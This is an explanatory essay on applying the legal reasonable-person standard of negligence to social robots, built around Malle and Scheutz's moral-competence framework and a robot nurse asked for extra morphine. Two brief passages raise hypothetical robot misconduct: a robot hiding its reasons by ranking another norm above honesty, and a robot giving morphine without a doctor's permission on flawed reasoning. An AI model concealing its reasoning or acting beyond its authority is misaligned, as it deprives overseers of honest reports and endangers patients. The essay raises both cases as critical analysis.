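# Moral competence in social robots and the reasonable-person standard

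## The reasonable-person standard and the robots it might apply to

The reasonable-person standard is a legal test that compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Its best-known use is in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts also use it to interpret contracts and to judge whether a police officer used too much force. The standard is used outside English-speaking countries too. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Nature of Reasonableness* that 40 of the 101 articles of the United Nations convention on international sales refer to what is reasonable, and that Polish and German lawyers also judge negligence by what a reasonable person would do.

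People make the same comparison outside court when they say that anyone sensible would have looked before reversing the car. Psychologists and engineers who want robots to work beside people and care for them now have to ask whether a robot's conduct could pass this test and, separately, whether the robot itself could answer for failing it.

### Negligence, step by step

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care (duty), failed to meet it (breach), and thereby caused (causation) an injury that the law compensates (harm). Courts use the reasonable-person standard to decide whether there was a breach. According to Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, the court asks whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected and that would have prevented the harm.

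The English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) shows all four steps. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan rented out. The hay was in such a state that people argued over whether it would catch fire. Menlove was warned repeatedly over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the haystack down, he said that "he would chance it". He made a kind of chimney through the hay, but it still heated up and caught fire, perhaps because of the chimney, according to the law report. The fire spread to his barn and stables, then destroyed the cottages.

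Menlove's counsel argued that he owed Vaughan no duty, because they had no contract and a landowner may put a haystack where he likes. The judges answered with the old principle that people must use their own property in a way that does not injure anyone else's. On causation, Chief Justice Tindal thought Menlove was as much the cause of the fire as if he had put a candle to the haystack, since everybody knows that badly stacked hay can ferment and ignite. The harm was plain enough, so the remaining question was whether Menlove had breached his duty.

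The trial judge told the jury to measure Menlove against the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's side wanted a new trial in which the jury would decide whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they argued, he should not be held liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest order of intelligence. The court refused. Tindal said that people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet, and that a test based on it would leave "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all".

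Lawyers call the standard objective, meaning that doing one's best is no defence. Five weeks of warnings and an insurance policy suggest that Menlove understood the risk, and one of the judges said that he evidently had the insurance office in mind. But the ruling does not depend on whether he did. According to teaching notes on *Vaughan v. Menlove* from the University of Western Ontario, a court may hold people to the standard even when they are incapable of reaching it. The reasons listed include predictability, problems of evidence and compensation for victims such as Vaughan, who had lost his cottages regardless of Menlove's abilities.

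### What "like circumstances" lets in

An objective standard can still take account of who is acting. The first American *Restatement of Torts* (1934), an influential summary of case law that Rane quotes, uses the standard of a reasonable man "under like circumstances", with an exception for children. The outcome then depends heavily on what counts as a circumstance. Courts usually compare a child with a careful child of the same age and experience, and a blind pedestrian with a careful person who cannot see. Professional skill raises the standard. A surgeon has to show the care of a competent surgeon, and cannot defend a mistake by arguing that a sensible layperson would have done the same.

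Courts do not always make these allowances. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a Minnesota court held a twelve-year-old driving a motorboat to the adult standard because other people on the water cannot tell that a child is driving and adjust for it. *How to make a reasonable person*, by Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, describes American practice as a hybrid in which many courts build physical disability and professional experience into the reasonable person but are less ready to do so for age, gender, cultural background or psychological conditions.

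Wu and colleagues also tested how ordinary people imagine a reasonable person. Groups of fifty Americans read eleven invented cases, each with a list of the defendant's characteristics and actions. One group, asked which features a reasonable person in the defendant's place would share with the defendant, selected 59% of them. Another group, asked which would be different, selected only 6%, and 95% of those were things the defendant had done. So people seem to start with the actual defendant and replace the bad choice. The features they keep are mostly ones that strike them as normal, which makes this method hard to apply to a robot. People have no settled idea of which features of a robot are normal, and a missing sensor could be seen as either a disability or a design fault.

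### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, since it states in advance exactly what compliance is. A grocery store's duty to clean up a spill is a standard. As Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) explain in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, the law requires the store to take reasonable care under the circumstances, not to finish within a fixed time such as three minutes. Somebody has to judge what reasonable care required, given how many customers were in the aisle and how many staff were on shift that day.

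Rules are easier to apply and plan around, but they give bad results in cases their drafters never thought of. As Tobia and colleagues summarise his view, the legal philosopher John Gardner saw reasonableness as a deliberate way for law to leave a question to ordinary reasoning, so that every relevant consideration can count. Rules exclude most of those considerations, and on Gardner's account they guide people more clearly but sacrifice justice.

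A programmer can quickly write a speed limit into a robot, but to follow the instruction "drive with reasonable care", the robot must recognise which features of a situation matter, including features that nobody listed beforehand.

### Foreseeability

Negligence also depends on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person would have expected this kind of harm. Nobody can guard against a danger that no one could have foreseen. The idea already appears in Tindal's opinion in the haystack case, where he cited an older decision about burning weeds near a boundary. Under that decision, the occupier would not be liable if a sudden wind that he could not foresee had carried the fire across.

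People can be liable for an accident even if they could not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Rane illustrates this with *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), which law students know as the flaming rat case. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol, on his employer's instructions, in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of one of the machines with petrol in its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. No reasonable person would have predicted the rat, but the court still imposed liability because an explosion is the kind of accident to expect from petrol near a flame. Rane applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that if people know that a kind of system behaves erratically, erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk of deploying it, even if nobody could have guessed the particular mishap.

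Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. An explosion may be foreseeable even if an explosion started by a burning rat is not. Hindsight also affects judgments of negligence. Tobia and colleagues report a mock-jury experiment by LaBine and LaBine (1996) about a therapist who had to assess how dangerous a patient was. The therapist acted identically in every case, but 24% of participants called the therapist negligent when told that the patient later became violent, compared with 6% when told that no violence followed.

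### Learned Hand's test

The most famous attempt to make reasonable care calculable comes from Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. A tug's crew, trying to shift a barge, accidentally set it adrift, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The employee who should have been watching the barge had gone ashore. Had the barge's owner been careless in leaving it unattended? Casebriefs, a website for law students, gives Hand's answer as a formula. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of injury without it and L the size of the injury. Leaving the precaution out is a breach if

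B < P × L.

To use invented figures for the haystack case, suppose that pulling the haystack down would have cost Menlove £10 in labour and spoiled hay, that the chance of a fire was 5%, and that a fire would do £500 of damage. The expected harm is 0.05 × £500 = £25, which is more than £10, so leaving the haystack standing was a breach. If the chance of fire had been 1%, the expected harm would have been £5, and Menlove could have left it standing.

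Strictly, the cost of a precaution should be compared with the expected harm it removes. A £1 chimney that cut the chance of fire from 5% to 4% would have been worth building, because it would have reduced the expected harm by £5. But £20 of expected harm would have remained, and Menlove could have removed that for £10, so taking the cheaper precaution would not have excused him from taking the more expensive one.

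The test usefully specifies what to weigh against what, but its weakness is that hardly anyone has the numbers. Farmers in 1835 did not know the probability that damp hay would ignite, and a court that estimates the figures afterwards already knows there was a fire. A deeper objection is about whose costs and benefits to count. Philosophers such as Arthur Ripstein base reasonableness on terms that free and equal people could all accept. On that view, Menlove cannot justify endangering Vaughan's cottages merely by showing that he saved more than Vaughan stood to lose. Tobia and colleagues note that the third *Restatement* treats burden, probability and severity as the primary factors in judging care but does not endorse the formula.

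Jurors may not weigh the costs and benefits of precautions at all. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) gave 99 Americans the facts of negligence cases. Participants read that either 90% or only 10% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution. Separately, the precaution either was or was not worth its cost by Hand's formula. What other people would have done affected the verdicts. The cost information did not, even in a second study that matched the two manipulations for strength. However, the instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which could itself have drawn participants' attention to what is usual.

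### Why the reasonable person is not the average person

The law has never accepted that "reasonable" just means "usual", though Jaeger's result might suggest it. Rane observes that the average driver sometimes texts at the wheel, which the reasonable driver does not do. Hand himself rejected custom as the measure in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new safety devices, so courts must have the last word. A literal average can also be an absurd standard. Justice Breyer of the U.S. Supreme Court once remarked that the statistically average American was a married, working, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree, and it would be odd to judge a teenage boy by what she would have done.

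Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, found that ordinary people place the reasonable amount of something between the average and the ideal. Three online experiments asked participants for average, ideal and reasonable quantities. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable delay. Two of the experiments, with 48 and 59 participants, used twenty everyday items such as hours of television and lies told per week. The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 items, and for 18 when participants imagined that they were on a jury. The other experiment had 217 participants and used thirteen items closer to legal practice, such as loan interest and building delays. The reasonable amount fell in between for 11 of the 13, with or without the legal framing.

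Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of the statistical and the prescriptive. The data support this, though the prescriptive part has more influence. In the thirteen legal items, judged ideals predicted judgments of the legally reasonable more strongly than judged averages did (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.36), and without the legal framing the averages added little. Similarly, in the trial example, the 10 weeks judged reasonable is much closer to the ideal of 7 than to the average of 17. Because these results are group means for isolated quantities, they do not show that any individual juror combines the two considerations when judging a real accident.

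The data might instead mean that people disagree about the ideal and that "reasonable" is the midpoint of their ideals. Tobia replies that reasonable amounts would then fall on both sides of the ideal, but nearly all fall on the side towards the average. In a follow-up with 2,351 participants in ten mostly European countries, Tobia and colleagues report that the concept has a shared core across languages and legal systems. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the accumulated evidence counts against both a cost-benefit reading and a demanding moral one. The question remains open, and Wu and colleagues cite opposing work by Baumgartner and Kneer (2025).

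The finding implies that a robot that copied what most people do would sometimes fall below the reasonable-person standard, while one that always did the ideal thing would exceed it.

### Social robots and the nurse with the morphine

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz use the term "social robot" for a robot that collaborates with people, looks after them or helps them. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle argues that such a robot cannot run on fixed responses because human behaviour is too varied for anyone to program every reply in advance. The robot must therefore make some decisions of its own, and to make them acceptably it must understand the norms of the community it works in. Malle and Scheutz include norms in what they call moral competence, along with moral vocabulary, judgment, decision and communication.

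Most of the social robots that people are likely to meet in 2026 are modest machines with one job each. They include animal-shaped companions in dementia care, talking tabletop devices for older people who live alone, carts that fetch supplies in hospitals, and wheeled robots that wait tables. Researchers are aiming for more. In August 2026 Robohub published an article from a summer school at Imperial College London on what a robot needs to converse with a whole room of people, and another on SceneSmith, a system in which AI agents build virtual kitchens, hotels and living rooms where robots can simulate everyday chores. This work is still some way from a robot that can work on a hospital ward at night. However, Malle expects narrow roles to help, because a robot that works only in a home for the elderly has far fewer norms to learn than a person does and need not know how to behave in a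 kindergarten.

His best example is a robot nurse. A cancer patient in pain begs it for more morphine, but the robot cannot reach the supervising doctor, who would have to approve the request. It must decide whether to give the morphine without approval.

A rule against giving extra doses without a doctor's approval would settle the matter at once. A standard requires looking at the circumstances, such as how severe the pain is, how much morphine the patient has already had and how long the doctor will be away. Harm is foreseeable either way, because too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing and too little means hours of avoidable suffering. Some precautions, such as reading the chart or ringing another doctor, take very little effort, so omitting them would be hard to excuse under Hand's test. If "like circumstances" includes the robot's role, the comparison is presumably with a competent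 nurse. In most hospitals such a nurse could not raise the dose on her own authority, but she would do more than refuse and leave the room.

### Meeting a standard and being held to it

If the robot does everything a competent nurse would have done, its conduct meets the standard. It does not follow that anyone could hold the robot to that standard if it had acted otherwise. Malle counts a clothes iron that switches itself off after a while as the simplest form of machine morality. A careful person would have switched it off too, but if the mechanism fails and the house burns down, nobody thinks the iron owes them an explanation. Menlove's conduct, by contrast, fell short of the standard, and the court held him to it even though his lawyers said he could do no better.

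Holding someone to a standard means treating them as answerable, as a fitting target of demands to explain, justify or make good what they did. Rane argues that AI systems should behave as reasonable people would, which is a claim about conduct, and then writes that powerful models "must be held accountable", which is a claim about answerability and needs its own argument. Rane's own example supports holding the company accountable instead. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information that its chatbot had given to customers.

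If the robot nurse gives the extra dose and the patient dies, a court could compare what the robot did with what a competent nurse would have done, without deciding anything about the robot's inner life. Proposals for a "reasonable robot" test take a similar approach. The comparison would not settle who owes the family an explanation or money. It could be the hospital, the manufacturer or the absent doctor. It could be the robot only if a robot can be answerable at all, and philosophers disagree about what that would require.

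## The elements of moral competence according to Malle and Scheutz

In *Integrating Robot Ethics and Machine Morality*, Malle (2016) asks which moral competences people expect of one another, because he thinks they will expect at least some of the same from any robot they are willing to have a social relationship with. He does not try to define one "true" moral competence, and he leaves aside philosophers' disagreements about whether an agent needs a body, consciousness, free will or even a soul. Researchers can study the competences people expect, build some of them into machines and keep testing whether people accept the machines as partners.

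The U.S. Office of Naval Research funded the work by Malle at Brown University and Scheutz at Tufts. When the grant began, Malle told Stacey (2014) in an interview for Brown that people normally equate moral competence with "doing the right thing". He said a competent person must also notice when others break norms, and be able to justify or apologise for their own violations. He planned to test prototypes by asking people whether they trusted the robot's judgments, found its explanations convincing and would put a loved one in its care. These tests measure whether people accept a robot, and a charming robot could do well on them while giving poor care.

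### How the list changed

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divided moral competence into four components: norms, with the language and concepts for communicating about them; moral cognition and affect; moral decision making and action; and moral communication. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) made moral vocabulary a separate, fifth element. *Learning How to Behave* (Malle and Scheutz, 2019) grouped the five into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication). By then, affect no longer appeared in the headings.

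The new grouping also changed how the elements depend on one another. In 2016 Malle held that judgment, decision and communication all require both norms and a vocabulary, because an agent cannot represent norms without the vocabulary. In the 2019 chapter, all three still require norms, but a robot needs the vocabulary mainly for communication. A hospital cart that never speaks but always gives way to a stretcher could therefore have some moral competence.

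### What each element does

Moral judgement, action and communication all depend on norms. Malle describes morality as a system of norms that a community adopts to align its members' behaviour with its interests. Some norms are concrete, such as shaking an offered hand, and others are abstract, such as respecting other people. Norms differ from goals, which robots already represent quite well. A goal is a state the agent wants to reach, whereas a norm also involves what other people do and expect, and following it often means acting against one's own wishes. For the robot nurse, finishing the medication round by ten is a goal and staying within the prescribed dose is a norm. Malle thinks it is pointless to program the whole network of human norms in advance, so a robot will have to learn most of the norms it needs.

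The moral vocabulary has words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations ("reckless", "thief") and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness"). It helps a robot understand people as well as speak to them, because moral words are a reliable sign that something morally important is happening. Malle suggests starting the robot with a few typical words and treating similar words as roughly equivalent. He and two colleagues looked for such words by asking 300 people about 28 verbs of moral criticism. Each participant rated all the verbs on one of twelve properties, such as how intense the critic's emotion was or how socially acceptable the criticism was. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, the intensity of the criticism and whether the critic directs it at the offender. A robot that knew a few verbs for each combination of the two could distinguish mildly criticizing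 a colleague to her face from complaining about her to others.

Moral cognition includes judging events as bad, wrong or permissible, which people do quickly, and blaming someone, which takes more information. That information includes what the person caused, whether they meant to and, if not, whether they could and should have prevented it. To judge an event, a robot has to pick it out from a stream of sights and words and compare it with the norms that apply in that setting. Malle proposes that the setting should activate a small set of norms, so the robot would not have to check every event against every norm it has stored.

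An agent can know the norms and still not know what to do, so decision making is a separate element. One of Malle's examples is a rescue robot that hears two faint voices in earthquake rubble, a child's and an older adult's, and must choose which to follow.

Malle and Scheutz consider communication necessary for people to regulate one another's behaviour, which they see as morality's most important social function. Communication builds on the other two activities, since a robot can only voice a judgment it has made, and can only explain a decision truthfully if it has some record of why it made it. All five elements depend on more basic capacities such as perception, causal reasoning and self-monitoring, and Malle acknowledges that he leaves their complex dependencies unexamined.

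### Partial competence and the threshold for agency

Malle and Scheutz draw two conclusions from their account. First, moral competence differs from moral agency, so engineers can build and test a competence without first proving that the machine is a moral agent, although philosophers dispute whether the two can be separated. Second, competence can be partial, since a robot may have only some of the elements, or have an element only to a degree, as children do. A care robot and a security robot may need different elements.

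Aiming for partial competence is a sensible way to plan research, but a partly competent robot is not entitled to a lower standard of care. A patient who presses the call button at night may be unable to tell that the robot nurse who answers understands norms only as well as a child does, just as other boaters may be unable to tell that the driver of a motorboat is twelve.

Malle and Scheutz separate competence from agency, but they predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and open to blame, once they perceive enough of the elements in it. The abstract on the website of Scheutz's laboratory gives the threshold as norms, a moral vocabulary and at least one of the other three elements. The paper's PDF gives it as norms and any one of the other four. If the silent hospital cart's rules about giving way count as norms, the cart meets the PDF's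 threshold, because it has norms and acts on them, but not the abstract's. Few people would blame a cart, so the abstract's version seems the more plausible prediction, although the PDF's fits better with the smaller role of vocabulary in the 2019 chapter.

Malle and Scheutz cite a study of a robot that spent time with toddlers in child care as evidence that people's attitudes can shift. The toddlers at first responded to the robot very differently than to other children, but after a few months they treated it as a peer. This suggests that familiarity matters, but it is weak support for the threshold, since toddlers can accept a playmate without thinking that it has obligations. Findings about how people treat robots also can't show by themselves that the treatment is justified, and someone would need to show that before holding the robot to a standard.

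### Signs of caring and choosing

Many people doubt that a machine could be moral because they doubt that it could feel anything or choose freely. Malle and Scheutz respond by asking what behaviour people take as evidence of caring or choosing. They see no need to invent a special "caring state" inside the robot. Evidence of caring could include a willingness to prioritise someone, pay attention, make an effort and help. If a robot's actions clearly show these things, Malle and Scheutz expect the actions to count for more than the mechanism that produced them.

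Malle and Scheutz take a similar approach to free will. They are more interested in what ordinary people mean by the term than in whether a machine could have an uncaused will. In his research with Andrew Monroe, Malle places conscious choice at the centre of this everyday concept. On this view, a robot that visibly considered its options and picked one for a reason would show people much of what they look for in free will.

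Malle is less sure what emotion contributes to moral judgment. He accepts that noticing a violation often brings a negative feeling, perhaps with bodily arousal and a change of expression, but finds it unclear what the feeling then causes. In his Robohub article he counts the absence of strong emotion as an advantage, because anger, envy and fear can bias moral decisions. He sees a similar advantage in the absence of selfishness. People need empathy and self-control partly to restrain their self-interest, whereas a well-built robot would give priority to benefiting others and have no self-interest to restrain.

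This works well for conduct. A patient whose robot nurse checks on her between rounds and keeps trying to reach a doctor is better off whether or not the robot feels anything. It works less well for answerability. When a human nurse stays on after her shift, her patients take it as a sign of caring because she has given up something she wanted. A robot that stays has given up nothing, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of caring, and a manufacturer could script it to increase sales.

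### What a court would ask about the robot nurse

Suppose the robot refuses the extra morphine, the patient spends the night in severe pain, and her family complains. Each of the five elements corresponds to a question somebody would ask.

| Element | Question about the robot nurse | Who would mainly ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Did it know that a nurse may not raise the dose alone, and also may not leave severe pain unreported? | The court |
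| Vocabulary | When the patient called the refusal cruel, did it understand that she was accusing it of something? | The family |
| Judgment | Did it recognise that leaving her in pain was itself a wrong, and one that somebody could prevent? | The court |
| Decision and action | Did it ring a second doctor, as a competent nurse would have done? | The court |
| Communication | Did it tell her why it refused and what it was doing to get help? | The family, and the court if silence made things worse |

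The question about decision and action is closest to the legal test of breach. The questions about norms and judgment help explain a failure, but a court could find the conduct unreasonable without answering them, because ignorance is no excuse after *Vaughan v. Menlove*.

The framework leaves out several parts of the reasonable-person test, most importantly foreseeability. Malle's account of blame includes working out afterwards whether someone could have prevented a harm, but none of the five elements is the ability to estimate beforehand how likely a second dose is to stop the patient's breathing. Malle and Scheutz do mention simulating possible futures, but expect this to be extremely difficult unless engineers narrow the range of causes and norms the robot has to consider. The framework also leaves out professional skill. A robot could have excellent norms and still misread a monitor,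 and the law would compare it with a nurse who reads monitors correctly.

Another question is how much care is enough. Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, just as a newborn does. If the nurses on a ward habitually skip the second check on a morphine dose, a robot that learned from them would skip it too, and under Learned Hand's ruling in *The T.J. Hooper*, the hospital could not excuse this by pointing to custom. More abstract norms, such as respect for patients, might lead the robot to question the habit. But the framework doesn't explain when the abstract norm should override the habit, which is a large part of what a jury decides when it calls something unreasonable.

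The framework also describes lasting capacities, whereas negligence law concerns conduct on a particular occasion. A highly competent robot can still act carelessly once, and safe behaviour doesn't require moral competence, since even a clothes iron can switch itself off at the right moment.

### Is competence more than a sum of elements?

The philosopher André Schmiljun has criticised the framework twice in the journal *Ethics in Progress*. In *Robot Morality*, Schmiljun (2017) takes Malle to say that a robot is morally competent only if it has all five elements, and objects that this treats morality like software that one can install. The corollary about partial competence contradicts the claim that a robot needs all five. Malle also told Stacey that hoping to build a single "moral module" would be a grave mistake, and that he expected a distributed network of processes.

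Schmiljun also objects to the individual elements. He asks why a robot needs human moral words when binary code is more precise, but he concedes that the words make sense if the robot is to communicate with people, which is the purpose of a social robot. A better objection is that a robot able to explain its reasons might also hide them if it ranked another norm above honesty. The communication element does not rule this out, so designers would have to give honesty a high priority in the robot's norm system.

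He also argues that a robot with all five elements would have to count as a person. Malle and Scheutz can reply that they distinguish competence even from moral agency, which is a weaker status than personhood. However, Malle also writes that robots' rights and duties will depend critically on their moral competences, so he cannot dismiss the question of status, although he can answer that status comes in degrees.

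Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, agrees that robots need moral competence but denies that it consists of separable parts that a designer can swap or leave out. He prefers the psychologist Georg Lind's theory, in which moral behaviour has two inseparable aspects. Moral orientation is the principles a person prefers, and moral competence is the ability to apply them consistently, and with attention to differences, as situations change. On this theory, someone can hold admirable principles and still apply them badly.

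Malle and Scheutz can fairly reply that they never claim the elements are independent. Norms underlie all three activities, and separating capacities to study them does not imply that they work separately. Schmiljun himself matches Lind's orientation to Malle's system of norms and Lind's competence to the other elements, and he thinks the two theories can be merged. Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology.

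The criticism does matter in practice for testing robots. Examiners could test the robot nurse on each element separately and pass it on all five without learning how it would handle the morphine request. There it has to recognise the pain, remember the dose limit, think of the second doctor and tell the patient what it is doing, all within a few minutes.

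## How a robot can represent, learn and act on norms

To weigh relieving a patient's pain against obeying a dose limit, the robot nurse needs both norms in a form that a computer can find, compare and revise. Malle and Scheutz model the robot's norms on human ones, although they say that research offers little guidance on how the mind represents norms. They say that contexts activate human norms, that people update them continually, and that the norms form hierarchies whose order can change.

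All three are hard to compute. People recognise a context from cues such as the room, the time of day, who is in charge, how well people know each other and what they are trying to do. A robot has to extract these cues from camera images and sound. Contexts also overlap. At three in the morning, a hospital room is both where people sleep and where staff give drugs, and the two contexts have different norms about switching on the light.

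To update its norms, a robot has to distinguish a new norm from repeated violations of an existing one. People do this by noticing what others expect, what they punish and how reliably they comply. A robot that only counted what people did might see three nurses skip the hand gel and conclude that the ward no longer requires it.

The hierarchy of norms runs from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) to values such as respect, with each level putting the one above it into practice. Within each level, some norms matter more than others, and their order can change with context, so a programmer cannot simply write one ranked list. Even ten norms have 3,628,800 possible rankings. In 2015 Malle and Scheutz still thought all of this was within reach for AI, especially in restricted settings.

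### Norms held with uncertainty

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, offer a method for handling context and updating. They write each norm as a context, an action and a deontic operator, which marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Each norm also has an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. The lower number, belief, is the support for the norm in the evidence, and the upper number, plausibility, is 1 minus the support against it. In one of their examples, the obligation to be quiet in a library has the interval [0.9, 1], so the evidence for it is strong. The ban on talking there has [0.3, 0.6], so the evidence is mixed and fairly thin.

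The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, and they distinguish ignorance from disagreement. A robot that has never seen a library starts at [0, 1] for every norm, while one that has watched hundreds of visitors and found them evenly split over a norm ends up near [0.5, 0.5] for it. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish the two robots.

The robot learns from sources, which can be people or signs on the wall. Each source endorses a norm, rejects it or leaves the matter open. After each one, the robot updates the interval:

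α (new) = p₁ × α (old) + p₂ × α (from the source)

β (new) = p₁ × β (old) + p₂ × β (from the source)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the robot relies on what it has already learned versus the new evidence. A source contributes 1 to both lines if it clearly endorses the norm and 0 if it clearly rejects it.

Suppose the robot nurse is new to a ward and has to learn whether staff may talk at normal volume at night. It uses p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, and it counts talking at normal volume as a yes and whispering as a no.

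| What the robot observes | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 1 |
| First nurse talks | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.00 |
| Second nurse whispers | 0.8 × 0.20 + 0 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Third nurse whispers | 0.8 × 0.16 + 0 = 0.13 | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Fourth nurse talks | 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 = 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 = 0.71 |

The interval narrows by a fifth with each observation, whatever the nurse does, so its width shows how much the robot has seen, not how much the nurses disagree. The result also depends on order, and would have been [0.36, 0.77] if the two nurses who whispered had come first and [0.23, 0.64] if they had come last. Giving more weight to recent evidence helps the robot follow a changing norm, but it also lets two careless nurses at the end of a shift undo much of what the robot learned earlier.

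### The human data

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes the evidence for the method, which comes from two experiments with pictures of everyday scenes. In the first, 100 people had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there, depending on their group. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions mentioned reading and 68% mentioned studying. The seven most frequent permissions for each of eight scenes make 56 in total, and only five of them appeared in more than one scene.

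In the second experiment, 360 people judged fourteen actions per scene, seven typical of the scene and seven taken from other scenes. People asked about permissions accepted 97% of the typical actions and 66% of the others. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. So people agree almost completely that typical actions are permitted but much less about other actions, and a robot would need most help with those.

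The researchers then gave the algorithm 30 participants' answers about a library and a jogging path, one person at a time. Its intervals narrowed towards the actual proportions of people who had said yes, and it kept the norms for the two places separate.

A harder test simulated two agents walking from a library into a boardroom. Only 42% of participants had thought talking permissible in the library, but all of them had in the boardroom. The first agent always knew which room it was in and learned the interval [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library, which contains the true figure of 0.42. The second was unsure of its location near the doorway, so it counted what it saw there towards both rooms and learned [0.57, 0.78] for the library. Sarathy and colleagues point out that this double counting gave the second agent more data and so a narrower interval, but the interval missed the true figure.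 An agent that is unsure where it is can therefore become more confident in a wrong norm. For example, a robot that confused a corridor with a patient's room could become fairly sure that people may chat beside a sleeping patient.

So far the method has learned only permissions, and only from survey answers, not from observations of behaviour in a real library. The computation also grows quickly with the number of actions, because the algorithm checks every combination of permitted and unpermitted actions. Six actions give 64 combinations and fourteen give 16,384. The method also does not turn an interval into a decision, such as whether the robot should talk if 42% of people think talking is fine.

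The bigger problem for the reasonable-person standard is that a robot could mistake common practice for permission. Survey respondents judged what is allowed, but a robot on a ward would mostly see what people do, and Sarathy and colleagues let it treat behaviour as endorsement. If staff habitually skipped the second check on morphine, the robot would learn that skipping it is permitted. The method can give more weight to more reliable sources, so a hospital could weight its written protocol far above the behaviour of a tired nurse. But then the robot would be relying on someone at the hospital to decide what reasonable care requires instead of learning it.

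### Why a few extra rules are not enough

Once a robot has norms, its designers must decide where in the software to use them. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz wants moral reasoning built deeply into the architecture, the overall organisation of the software that controls the robot. He argues that ordinary safety measures fail in situations the designers did not imagine. In one of his examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts moving while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat jumps off and sprains its ankle.

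Scheutz makes his case by trying to patch a simple robot that has the rule "in situation S, do A". If A is wrong in S, the programmer can add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check first. The robot may then stand still, which can also be wrong, so the programmer forbids that and tells the robot to pick the best permitted action. But in some situations every option is forbidden. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility, the number it uses to rank outcomes, but that number may not reflect who gets hurt. If the programmer adds moral penalties to the calculation, other penalties can still outweigh them. A robot might call for help and wait when it should carry a badly injured person to hospital, because carrying uses too much energy.

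He concludes that robots need explicit representations of norms and a way to reason about them, and that the only other way to minimise harm is to ban autonomous robots. This conclusion is too strong, although the patching argument shows that a list of forbidden actions is incomplete. A hospital could also limit what its robot can do, for example by locking the drug cabinet, or keep a person close enough to call. For a supply cart, those measures are cheaper and easier to check. Explicit reasoning is hard to avoid only when a robot must choose among actions that each violate some norm.

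The first open question on Scheutz's list is how a robot detects that a situation is morally charged. In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) propose comparing the situation with scenes in the robot's memory. In their example, a kitchen robot is about to bring someone a knife. The closest match is an attack with a baseball bat, which has a similarity score of 0.447. A surprise bouquet of flowers scores 0.429, and a cook who warns people while carrying a hot saucepan past them scores 0.291. Because the closest scene is a moral violation, the robot changes its plan and alerts the person before approaching. The saucepan scene then becomes the best match, and the robot goes ahead.

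This is an attractive way to reach a sensible, unwritten norm about knives. But the attack and the bouquet were only 0.018 apart, and if the bouquet had come first, the robot would have approached without a warning.

### When norms conflict

In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle wrote a version of the robot nurse's problem in deontic logic. The robot has a duty to relieve pain, but it is banned from giving medication without permission from a supervisor it cannot reach, so it must give the drug and must not give it. In standard deontic logic, such a conflict makes every action obligatory, including those unrelated to the patient, so the robot gets no guidance.

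The paper suggests resolving the dilemma with Kant's principle that "ought implies can". The robot cannot obtain permission, so it has no duty to obtain it. Scheutz and Malle then let the robot also drop the ban on giving the drug without permission. This does not follow, because the robot can still refrain from giving the drug. The mistake matters little in their example, where the drug is harmless, but a robot that gave morphine on the same reasoning could kill the patient.

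In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) describe software that looks for a way to avoid doing wrong before it weighs one wrong against another. They modified the Action Manager, the part of their robot architecture that carries out plans, to check each action against a set of impermissible ones. When it finds a match, it first looks for a permissible alternative, which may require a new plan. If there is none, a moral reasoner decides whether to override the ban. The system also records its steps so that the robot can justify them afterwards.

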